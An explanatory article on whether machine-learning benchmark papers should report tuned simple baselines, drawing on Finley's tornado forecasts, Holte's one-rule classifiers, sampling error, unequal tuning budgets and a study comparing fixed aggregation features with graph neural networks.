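# Should benchmark papers have to report strong simple baselines?

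## Benchmarks, baselines and the question at issue

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare methods or models. A baseline is a method that researchers report next to their own so that readers can judge how much the new one adds. A new program that labels 91% of a benchmark's pictures correctly is impressive if an older, simpler program manages 70%, but much less so if the older program also manages 91%.

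Careers and research programmes depend on benchmark comparisons. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm rests largely on its beating the best results so far on a relevant benchmark. A researcher who picks a weak baseline can therefore publish an improvement that isn't real. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) list cases from clinical prediction, cell biology, time-series forecasting and recommendation systems in which the reported advance shrank or vanished when later researchers ran simpler methods properly. People disagree about whether researchers should have to make this check themselves before they publish.

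### How a benchmark comparison works

A benchmark consists of one or more datasets, one or more metrics (scoring rules) and a way to combine the scores, according to Ruder in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. A model with 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%.

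Researchers first split the data into training data and test data. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model makes fewer mistakes on the training data. The researchers don't use the test data until the end, when they measure the score that the paper reports.

A third portion, the validation data, is kept separate from the training and test data. Most methods have settings that somebody must choose before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the size of each correction during training. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters, and tuning is the search for good ones. The researcher trains the model under many settings, scores each version on the validation data and runs only the best one on the test data. Someone who instead tried 200 settings on the test data and published the highest score would partly be picking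 the setting that happened to suit those examples. When Ellington and colleagues had a language model write baselines, they kept the test answers outside the closed software environment in which it worked and chose among its attempts by validation score alone.

The tuning budget is the number of settings a researcher tries, or the computing power used, before reporting a method's score. A bigger budget tends to raise the score of almost any method. If one method gets 200 tries and the other runs on default settings, the gap between their scores partly measures tuning effort. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers methods that learn by trial and reward, treats a baseline as an experimental control, which researchers should tune with comparable care while stating the budget. The book's sample statement gives every algorithm the same 30 validation runs and takes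 the final results from five simulated traffic runs reserved for them. Practice often falls short of this. In graph learning, where the data are networks of linked points, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers analysed include a result for which an earlier paper had recorded a significantly better value with the same method.

### What a new method is compared with

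Four kinds of comparison appear in benchmark papers, and each answers a question of its own.

| Comparison | What runs beside the new method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | A rule that learns almost nothing, such as always giving the most common answer | Has the method learned anything? |
| Tuned simple baseline | A cheap, well-understood method, with settings searched as carefully as the new method's | Can a simpler kind of model do as well? |
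| Ablation | The new method with one component removed | Does that component help? |
| State-of-the-art comparison | The best existing methods of similar complexity | Does the new method beat its rivals? |

A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. Suppose a hospital team builds a large neural network to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. The network beats both last year's networks and the rule of predicting that nobody comes back, and its accuracy drops whenever the team removes a component. A tuned logistic regression, a classical method that adds up weighted inputs, could still match it. The ablations cannot show this because they start from the elaborate network and remove one piece at a time. The comparison with last year's networks cannot show it either if they were all elaborate too.

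Some baselines use fixed features, which are inputs computed by a rule or by a network not trained on the task, so that only the classifier on top learns. A withheld-input baseline lacks information that the task should require. For example, a program might answer questions about photographs without receiving the photographs.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known defeat by a trivial predictor comes from meteorology. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each one stated whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes over the next several hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

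| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% (the 28 hits plus the 2,680 correct negatives, out of 2,803). Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, with 51 mistakes instead of Finley's 95.

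Yet Finley's forecasts were much better than chance. If 100 warnings were spread at random over the 2,803 occasions, 51 of them with tornadoes, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 would be correct. Finley had 28. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, concludes that the forecasts had real skill, though not necessarily any practical value. Accuracy is a poor measure of that skill because tornadoes are so rare that the percentage depends mostly on easy correct negatives. Stephenson also works out the result if Finley had tossed a coin over each warning and kept only about half of them. Hits would have fallen from 28 to 14 and false alarms from 72 to 37, so accuracy would have risen to 97.4% despite the loss of half the correct warnings.

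Gilbert and others soon proposed replacements. Gilbert first left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. He then subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source part of the time and guesses at random otherwise, and asked what share of the time the forecaster would have to consult the source to produce Finley's table. The answer is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

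M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, applied the correction for chance to Finley's own percentage in 1888. The calculation has a form that scientists still use:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

Random forecasts with the same number of warnings would be right about 94.7% of the time. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, which is 0.355 of the way from 94.7% to 100%. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on this measure, as it does on Peirce's measure and Gilbert's corrected one.

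If the constant forecast's 98.2% replaces random guessing as the reference, Finley's skill drops from 0.355 to −0.86, even though his forecasts are the same. Meteorologists now use "skill" to mean accuracy relative to a stated standard, such as chance, climatology (the usual weather for the place and season) or persistence (the assumption that present weather will continue). By 1889, H. H. Clayton had stated the principle that forecasts are valuable only to the extent that they outdo what anyone could achieve by stating well-known facts about the climate.

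The path from 1884 to present practice was indirect. Murphy found that meteorologists largely overlooked this early work for a century and kept reinventing it, which is why Doolittle's measure is now named after Heidke, who published it in 1926. Doolittle himself thought little of the measure, because he considered a percentage that mixed rare events with common ones worthless and believed that correcting it for chance only made that harder to see. The idea has nonetheless reached machine learning. Ellington and colleagues grade their automatic baselines with a fraction of the same form, in which the trivial predictor scores 0 and the published deep-learning method scores 1.

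### One-rule classifiers in 1993

Machine-learning researchers of the early 1990s used a trivial baseline, always predicting the most common class, which was easy to beat on most datasets. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested a slightly stronger one, a program that looks at only one attribute of each example. He compared it with C4, then a leading program for building decision trees, which can ask many questions in sequence. Holte trained both on two-thirds of a dataset, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged 25 repetitions. C4 was more accurate on all 16 datasets, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Two datasets account for much of that gap, a chess endgame collection (67.6% for the single rule against 99.2% for C4) and a soybean collection (81.0% against 97.5%). On the other 14, the average gap was 3.1 points.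 Holte proposed one-rule accuracy as a new baseline, since it takes little more computation than the old one and is often much harder to beat. C4 is long out of date and the largest dataset had 8,124 examples, but the results showed how little of the measured success on popular datasets depended on complicated rules.

### When a benchmark stops separating methods

Finley used a poor measure, and the datasets in Holte's study left little for a complicated method to add. With either problem, a benchmark loses discriminative power, the ability to separate methods by more than the noise in their scores. Some noise is unavoidable because a test set is a sample, and a different sample would give slightly different scores.

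*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both cases, the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically. The benchmark is saturated if those scores are also close to the highest level it seems to allow, and stagnated if they are still some way below it. For example, if five systems score around 97% on a test with a few wrong answers in its key, the test is probably saturated. If they all score around 40%, it has stagnated, and a new kind of model may one day score clearly higher. The two are hard to separate in practice because researchers seldom have good estimates of either the noise or the highest achievable score. A benchmark on which systems match human performance is not necessarily saturated, since those systems may still differ measurably from one another. Saturation is also not always a problem.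 Akhtar and colleagues note that it can mean the task is solved, if the benchmark was a valid test.

A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a pattern in the dataset that gives away answers without requiring the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Ruder's example is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits, and a model can often pick the right answer from the hypothesis alone. A high score on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the two sentences.

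Researchers who lose confidence in a benchmark may repair, replace or retire it. Retiring it means deciding to stop using all or part of it as evidence of progress.

### The question at issue

Some researchers want to make reporting simple baselines a rule. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, recommend that every future study in their part of graph learning include a tuned baseline with fixed features. They also recommend that the field re-evaluate datasets on which that baseline reaches the state of the art, and retire them where appropriate. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) similarly calls for two essential baselines in evaluations of methods that choose which columns of a dataset to keep. One is keeping every column, and the other is a quick method that scores the columns and keeps the best few.

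Such a rule might be unfair. The feature-selection paper concedes that, in a field without standard baselines, a researcher can always find a rationale for including one or dropping another, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an unfair baseline can make a good method look weak. The rule would also add work, since tuning a second method as carefully as the first takes computing power and time. Oh (2026), in *Position*, suggests that researchers instead claim no more than their results support, which would require no extra experiments.

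A tie between a simple method and an elaborate one is also hard to interpret. The dataset may not require what the elaborate method adds, someone may have trained the elaborate method badly, or the measure may be too blunt to separate the two, as accuracy was for Finley. The case for making tuned simple baselines compulsory, and for reconsidering the datasets they solve, depends on how often researchers can work out which explanation is correct.

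## What a simple baseline can and cannot prove

Suppose a tuned logistic regression and a large neural network both score about 90% on a benchmark. The tie has at least five possible explanations. More than one can be true, and each needs a separate follow-up test.

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The task does not need the extra machinery | Train both methods the same way on data known to need it | The complex method wins there but still ties here |
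| The complex method is undertrained | Search more of its settings and train it for longer | Its score rises above the baseline's |
| The metric is insensitive | Score the same predictions with another metric, or damage a model on purpose | The other metric separates the methods, or the damaged model keeps its score |
| The test set is too small | Calculate the margin of error, then add test items | The margin is wide, and a gap appears with more items |
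| Both methods use a shortcut | Remove the suspected pattern from the test data | Both scores fall sharply |

A logistic regression that only counts words cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If a neural network beats it on sentences like these but ties with it on film reviews, the reviews probably don't require word order. Without the first result, the tie might only mean that the network had failed to learn word order. The word-order sentences serve as a positive control, a case with a known difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan used positive controls in a study of language-model output, along with a null test that compared two samples from the same model. A trustworthy measure should find a difference in the positive control and none in the null test.

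Some metrics in use can give a better program the same score as a worse one. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that this can happen with programs that learn to place similar items close together and different ones far apart, because the three metrics usually applied to them do not reward wider separation between classes. The choice of metric is also central to a dispute in cell biology over predictions of gene perturbations.

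Liao and colleagues describe a shortcut learned by classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant groups of patients. A simple classifier and a complex one could both learn to spot drains, so equal scores wouldn't show which was better at finding untreated patients.

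### Sampling error

Suppose one model gets 90% of 1,000 independent test items right and another gets 91%. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one random sample of items to the next. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.95 points for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.95² + 0.90²), or about 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true gap could plausibly lie between −1.6 and +3.6 points, and the observed one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

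The interval is also poor evidence that the models are equal, because it includes a lead of more than three points. A researcher who wants to claim a tie should decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit.

This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. If they answered the same items, a paired comparison is usually more precise. Items that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the gap, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out. If *q* is the share of items on which exactly one model is right and *d* is the gap, the standard error is √((*q* − *d*²)/*n*). For the same 90% and 91% on 1,000 items, it depends on how often the models disagree:

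| Items only the 91% model got right | Items only the 90% model got right | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 81 | 1.31 points | 0.8 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.95 points | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.55 points | 1.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.45 points | 2.2 |

The top row shows what to expect if the models' mistakes were unrelated, and it matches the unpaired result. In the bottom row, the one-point gap is statistically significant by the usual threshold of 1.96. Two papers could therefore report the same accuracies but justify different conclusions, and readers would need the item-level results to see which conclusion each paper supports.

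Pairing often helps less than the bottom row suggests. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. This matches the second row, where a one-point lead is still noise.

Language models also add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison, or by 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each question in a paired comparison reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

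In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 8,700. Related questions add less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

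### The best of many settings

Tuning can produce a gap between equally good methods even when the test set is enormous. Suppose a method's scores under different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a researcher tries *n* settings at random, the best score is below some value *v* only if every one of the *n* scores is below it:

P(best of *n* ≤ *v*) = P(one score ≤ *v*)ⁿ

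The expected best score follows from this formula. It rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Settings tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best, in points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

A researcher who tries 100 settings of a new method and one random setting of an equally good baseline should therefore expect a lead of about 1.25 points. The new method would come out ahead 100 times out of 101, because all 101 scores come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest. Default settings are often better than random ones, so the lead in a real paper may be smaller.

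*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula to draw what researchers now call a tuning curve, which plots the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. It needs no extra experiments, since tuning has already produced the scores. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random settings each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 settings, and the neural network scored higher after that. Someone who stopped at 10 would have found a tie and might have wrongly concluded that the network added nothing.

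Tuning curves are uncertain. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two kinds of neural network on a collection of news articles, using two samples of 25 settings. One sample suggested that the more complex network eventually outperformed the simpler one, and the other suggested that it never did. They developed confidence bands for tuning curves so that readers can see when there is too little data to tell which model is better.

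### Lasting gains and lucky picks

The 1.25 points can be a lasting improvement, luck or both. Some settings are better than others, and a model that uses them will keep its advantage on new data. But a validation score also contains noise from the choice of items and from the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, so the setting with the highest score tends to be both good and lucky.

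Hu and Tang separate true quality from noise with a formula from animal breeding. If the true quality of the settings has standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation *e*, the share of the winner's advantage that should last on new data is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). With *s* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.3, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, and the share is 0.64. About 0.8 of the 1.25 points should therefore last, and 0.45 should disappear. If the settings did not differ in quality, the entire gain would disappear.

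Validation scores can overstate accuracy much more when the validation set is smaller. Hu and Tang ran language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small validation set. With 16 validation questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Luck can also inflate scores much less than a simple calculation implies. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined a program that tried many models and reported whichever did best on the test data. From the standard error of a single model's score, they calculated that this could inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points, but the measured inflation was 0.27 points. All the models were scored on the same items, so an easy sample raised every score and gave no model an advantage. Liao and colleagues similarly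 report that a decade of repeated use caused little or no overfitting on several popular test sets, including ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Holding back the test data until the end keeps lucky selection from inflating the reported score, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If the new method gained 0.8 points of real improvement from a tuning search that wasn't run for the baseline, that gain will also appear on the test set, and adding test items will only make the lead look more convincing.

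Luck with random seeds has to be checked separately, by retraining the winning settings several times. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, offer a way to estimate its effect from the hyperparameter search itself. They trained 1,024 models in each of three experiments and found that the best scores followed a distribution with one term for the average score of the best settings and another for seed noise. Researchers can fit this distribution to estimate how well a method performs at its best settings without counting a lucky seed in its favor.

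### What an equal tuning budget means

Equal tuning could mean the same number of trials, the same computing power or the same human effort. Suppose logistic regression takes a minute to train and a neural network takes an hour. Thirty trials of each would take half an hour for the regression and 30 hours for the network. If each had 30 hours instead, the regression would get 1,800 trials and the network 30.

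Giving each method the same number of tuning trials can also favour the method with fewer settings that matter. Thirty random trials may cover two important settings fairly well but ten poorly. Lourie, He and Cho find that random search makes faster progress when the effective number of settings is low.

Comparing methods at equal computing power reflects what a user with a fixed budget would get, but the winner may depend on the size of the budget. Dodge and colleagues tested three ways of representing words in a classifier that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. With less than two hours of training time, simple word vectors did best. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo, an early language model, did best with its parameters fixed. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo further on the task.

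A stated time limit is not enough to make a comparison fair, because programs may exceed it. Zhang and Zhao examined their own program, Orcetra, which chooses and tunes models automatically. With a limit of 60 seconds, it appeared to win on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established rivals, AutoGluon and FLAML. But Orcetra checked the clock only between models and ran for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML. Zhang and Zhao then enforced the limit from outside, gave each program an equal share of the machine and stopped Orcetra from choosing its model on the test data. On the 143 datasets they reran, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead was no longer statistically significant. They attribute about 5 percentage points of the fall to selection on the test data and most of the rest to unequal computing time. In the original comparison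 with FLAML, the probability of such a lopsided result by chance was below 10⁻⁴⁴, which ruled out chance as the explanation but not an unfair comparison.

Human effort is the hardest to equalise. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that once a class of models becomes popular, more researchers tune it and discover better configurations. A later user starts with sensible default settings and search ranges, and 30 trials within a well-chosen range can be far more useful than 30 within a guessed one. Copying settings from one method to the other does not solve the problem, because the best settings for one optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model during training) may be poor for another, as Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

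The appropriate computing budget depends on the claim. A paper that recommends a method to users should compare scores at equal budgets, with tuning included. To show that a task requires a complex model, researchers should tune both methods until more tuning stops improving their scores, even if one takes far more computing power. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, suggest evaluating the whole procedure by asking how well a system would do on average on fresh data after tuning with each budget. Reporting results for several budgets lets readers with different resources reach different conclusions from the same experiment.

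### Why a win does not identify its cause

Even in a fair comparison, a higher score may not come from the part of the method that the paper is named after. Liao and colleagues give the example of PPO, a popular algorithm for learning from rewards. PPO introduced a new way of updating the model, but its code also contained several refinements that its predecessor, TRPO, lacked, such as better starting values and rescaled rewards. When other researchers tested both algorithms with and without the refinements, PPO without them did worse than TRPO with them. PPO still did better when both or neither had the refinements, so the new update helped, but less than the refinements did.

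The two published programs differ in both algorithm and refinements, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. Testing all four combinations of algorithm and refinements separates their effects. Similarly, in image recognition, a collection of training tricks raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an established network, by four percentage points, putting it ahead of newer networks whose supposed advantage was a better design.

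A method may even beat its rivals more often for reasons outside the method. Zhang and Zhao added a step to Orcetra that combined several models, and its wins on numerical prediction tasks rose from 70 to 91 out of 131. But Orcetra did not select the combined model for any of the datasets, and its scores were unchanged on 117 of them. The computer was busier during the second run, so the rivals, which mostly kept to their time limits, tried fewer models and did worse.

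### Internal and external validity

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation problems in machine learning and divided the problems into two groups. Internal validity concerns whether a conclusion is right for one dataset and its metric. External validity concerns whether it also holds for other datasets and the broader task they represent.

When a simple baseline ties with a more complex method, undertraining and a small test set threaten the internal validity of the result, since a better experiment on the same dataset might break the tie. An insensitive metric or a shortcut threatens external validity. The two methods may really have equal scores, but the scores are a poor guide to the ability researchers care about. If the dataset does not require the more complex method, the tie is correct for that dataset, but researchers still have to find out whether the methods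 also tie on other datasets for the same task.

One benchmark is weak evidence of how methods compare elsewhere. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, using only four tasks at a time. Six different models came first across the 70 possible selections. Yet Liao and colleagues examined 103 machine-learning papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. If a simple baseline ties a complex method on three datasets, that is a good reason to doubt that those datasets demonstrate the complex method's value, but a weak reason to abandon the method everywhere.

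## Fixed features against trained graph networks

Graph learning provides one of the most thorough tests of a simple baseline. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might record the words the paper uses. Node classification means predicting a label for each node, such as the paper's subject, when only some nodes are labeled for training.

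The standard method is the graph neural network, or GNN. In each layer, every node combines its neighbours' feature lists into one list and transforms the result using parameters learned in training. After two layers, a node has information from its neighbours' neighbours, which are two hops away. In principle, the network can learn what to pass along at each step. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz asked whether this learning is necessary or whether simple averages and totals would do.

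### How the fixed features work

Their method, Fixed Aggregation Features (FAF), combines the neighbours' features before any training starts. It uses fixed functions called reducers, such as the mean, sum, maximum and minimum. For a node *v* with features *x*(*v*) and a reducer *r*, the calculation is:

*h*₀(*v*) = *x*(*v*)

*h*ₖ(*v*) = *r* of the values *h*ₖ₋₁(*u*), taken over all neighbours *u* of *v*

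The computer repeats the second line for *K* hops and for every reducer in a chosen set *R*, then appends all the results to the node's original features. A node that starts with |*x*| features ends with |*x*|(1 + |*R*|*K*). The only trained part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that receives one row of numbers per node and has no access to the edges.

Suppose four papers form a chain, B–A–C–D, and the single feature is how often each paper uses the word "protein". With two reducers (mean and maximum) and two hops, each paper gets 1 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 5 numbers:

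| Paper | Own value | Mean, 1 hop | Mean, 2 hops | Maximum, 1 hop | Maximum, 2 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Paper A's neighbours are B and C, so its one-hop mean is (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Its two-hop mean is the average of B's and C's one-hop means, (1 + 5)/2 = 3. This average includes A's own value because A is a neighbour of both B and C.

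Real rows are much longer. Cora, a citation graph, has 2,708 papers with 1,433 features each, so four reducers and three hops produce 1,433 × 13 = 18,629 numbers per paper. Many of these columns are redundant. When Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz removed every column that was a sum of multiples of other columns, 2,708 remained and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.3%.

Fixed reducers lose some information about a node's neighbourhood. If every node belongs to one of several types, the one-hop sum counts the neighbours of each type. This describes the neighbourhood fully, except for which neighbour is which. The two-hop sum loses more. For a paper with two neighbours, it might count five biology papers two citations away, but not show whether the neighbours cite four and one of them or three and two.

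### Results on 14 datasets

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz tested FAF on 14 common datasets with 890 to 48,921 nodes each, including citation graphs, co-author networks and networks of products that Amazon customers buy together. They measured accuracy on twelve datasets and ROC-AUC on the other two, Minesweeper and Questions. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

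Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz compared FAF with three established networks, GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, using the settings that Luo, Shi and Wu had found in *Classic GNNs Are Strong Baselines* (2024). In the results they reprint from that study, retuning raised GCN's accuracy from 73.7% to 91.3% on the Roman-Empire dataset and from 89.7% to 94.0% on Amazon-Computer. After retuning, the three networks rivalled graph transformers and other newer designs.

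Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz searched the same ranges of settings for FAF, along with the depth of the MLP, which makes a grid of 2,700 combinations. They chose the set of reducers for each dataset by validation score. The table shows seven of the 14 results, next to the scores of an MLP that received only each node's own features:

| Dataset | MLP without neighbours | FAF | Best of three GNNs | FAF minus GNN |
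|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 68.22 | 80.96 | 80.00 | +0.96 |
| Amazon-Computer | 87.75 | 94.01 | 93.91 | +0.10 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 49.04 | 55.09 | 55.51 | −0.42 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.80 | 95.37 | 96.21 | −0.84 |
| Citeseer | 57.22 | 70.48 | 72.72 | −2.24 |
| Minesweeper | 51.74 | 90.00 | 97.72 | −7.72 |
| Roman-Empire | 66.43 | 78.11 | 91.05 | −12.94 |

According to the paper's abstract, FAF rivals or outperforms the best networks on 12 of 14 datasets. In the main text, FAF is ahead on five, level on five (within 1% or within the margin of error) and behind on four. The counts differ because the abstract's 12 include Citeseer and Cora, where FAF trails by 2.2 and 1.5 points and which the main text counts as behind.

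All five of FAF's leads are smaller than one point and no larger than the usual variation between runs, so they are better described as ties. Some results in the "level" group are small but consistent losses. On Coauthor-CS, the gap is several times the variation between runs, and FAF's error rate is about 22% higher than GraphSAGE's (4.63% compared with 3.79%). Overall, FAF came within about two points of the best trained network on 12 datasets and fell far behind on two.

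That result depended on tuning the networks first. Against GCN's older scores, FAF would have tied on Minesweeper and won by more than four points on Roman-Empire. GAT's older scores would still have beaten FAF on both. But a researcher who ran only an untuned GCN could have reported that fixed features were at least as good as trained networks on the two datasets where trained networks help most.

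FAF usually trains quickly, but not always. On Amazon-Ratings it took 46 seconds with four reducers, while GCN took 140. On Coauthor-Physics, where each node starts with 8,415 features, it took 2,383 seconds and GCN took 65.

### Which parts of the method matter

The MLP without neighbours is far behind on most of these datasets and barely beats guessing on Minesweeper, so the edges clearly carry useful information. But most of the 14 datasets don't seem to require a network that learns how to combine information from neighbours.

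Most of the useful information is also close by. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz varied the number of hops while keeping the four reducers:

| Hops | Amazon-Computer | Amazon-Ratings | Coauthor-CS | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.41 | 53.61 | 95.11 | 65.80 |
| 2 | 93.76 | 53.88 | 95.37 | 69.40 |
| 4 | 93.93 | 54.67 | 95.31 | 51.48 |
| 8 | 94.12 | 54.81 | 95.17 | 42.12 |

On three of these datasets, everything beyond the first hop adds about one point or less. On Citeseer, the extra columns eventually seriously hurt performance, which suggests that the MLP overfits them.

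Earlier attempts to simplify GNNs often kept only the last hop and put a single linear layer on top, and either choice can lower accuracy. Using the last hop alone lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 92.4% on Amazon-Photo and from 54.4% to 48.9% on Amazon-Ratings. Keeping all hops but replacing the MLP with a linear layer lowered accuracy to 47.8% on Amazon-Ratings, but by only 0.3 points on Cora. On Chameleon, a small dataset with noisy scores, both simplifications did slightly better than the full method.

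A researcher who compared GraphSAGE or GAT with the linear version on Amazon-Ratings would have found a gap of more than seven points and might have concluded that the dataset needs a trained GNN. The stronger baseline reduces the gap to less than half a point. A rule that asks for "a simple baseline" without saying how strong it must be would allow either comparison.

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz also tried a reducer that loses no information. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, from the 1950s, implies that a fixed function can pack several numbers into one so that a later function can recover them all. This is similar to interleaving decimal digits, which turns 0.25 and 0.71 into 0.2751 and lets both be read back. The packing has to be discontinuous, so almost identical neighbourhoods can receive very different codes.

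The lossless reducer usually did worse than a plain average, even though in theory it makes training the aggregation unnecessary. On Cora, the MLP's final training accuracy was 14.29%, the same as guessing among seven equally common subjects. On Amazon-Ratings, it correctly classified 99.9% of the training data but only 51.5% of the test data. The exception was Roman-Empire, where the lossless reducer scored 80.3%, the best of any fixed version but still more than 10 points behind GCN. Lost information therefore probably explains part of FAF's deficit on that dataset.

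Minesweeper shows more concretely what an average can and cannot capture. The graph is a game board, the labels mark the mines, and each visible square's features give the number of mines next to it. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz found that the MLP relied most on the share of neighbouring squares that show a zero. If any neighbour shows a zero, the square cannot contain a mine. If none does, the square may contain a mine, or its neighbours may be next to mines elsewhere. Telling these cases apart requires combining clues from several squares, and averaging discards some of the detail needed.

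### Easy datasets or badly trained networks

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz offer two possible reasons for the ties. The useful information in most standard datasets may lie within one or two hops, where fixed reducers preserve it well. Or the datasets may contain more useful information, but current GNNs fail to learn any aggregation that extracts more than a mean or sum does. These are the first two explanations for a tie from the previous section, and either would produce the scores seen in the experiment.

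In the hop experiment, scores level off after two hops, which seems to favour the first reason. But the experiment cannot show that more distant nodes hold nothing useful. Fixed reducers lose more information with each hop, so scores would also level off if repeated averaging had blurred useful information from those nodes.

Studies of how GNNs train give some support to the second reason. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz note that these networks often fit the training data almost immediately, so the version with the best validation score may come from before the network has learned a useful aggregation. They also cite work in which GAT, which is supposed to learn how much weight to give each neighbour, could not fully ignore unhelpful ones. In their own experiments, dropping edges between dissimilar nodes before averaging raised FAF from 53.1% to 54.4% on Amazon-Ratings and from 79.6% to 80.4%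 on WikiCS, and they argue that GAT would make similar gains if it could learn to ignore those edges. This evidence is weak because GAT already scored higher than the improved FAF on both datasets, so it may already have learned to ignore them.

Trained networks clearly beat fixed features on Minesweeper and Roman-Empire, which makes these datasets positive controls. The results show that GNNs can learn something extra, but not what it is. The best networks on these datasets use about 10 to 15 layers and residual connections, which carry a node's earlier information past the aggregation step. Luo and colleagues found that scores on both datasets fell when they removed the residual connections, and FAF has no equivalent of these connections. The advantage could therefore come from how the networks mix information from different distances rather than from a better way of combining neighbours.

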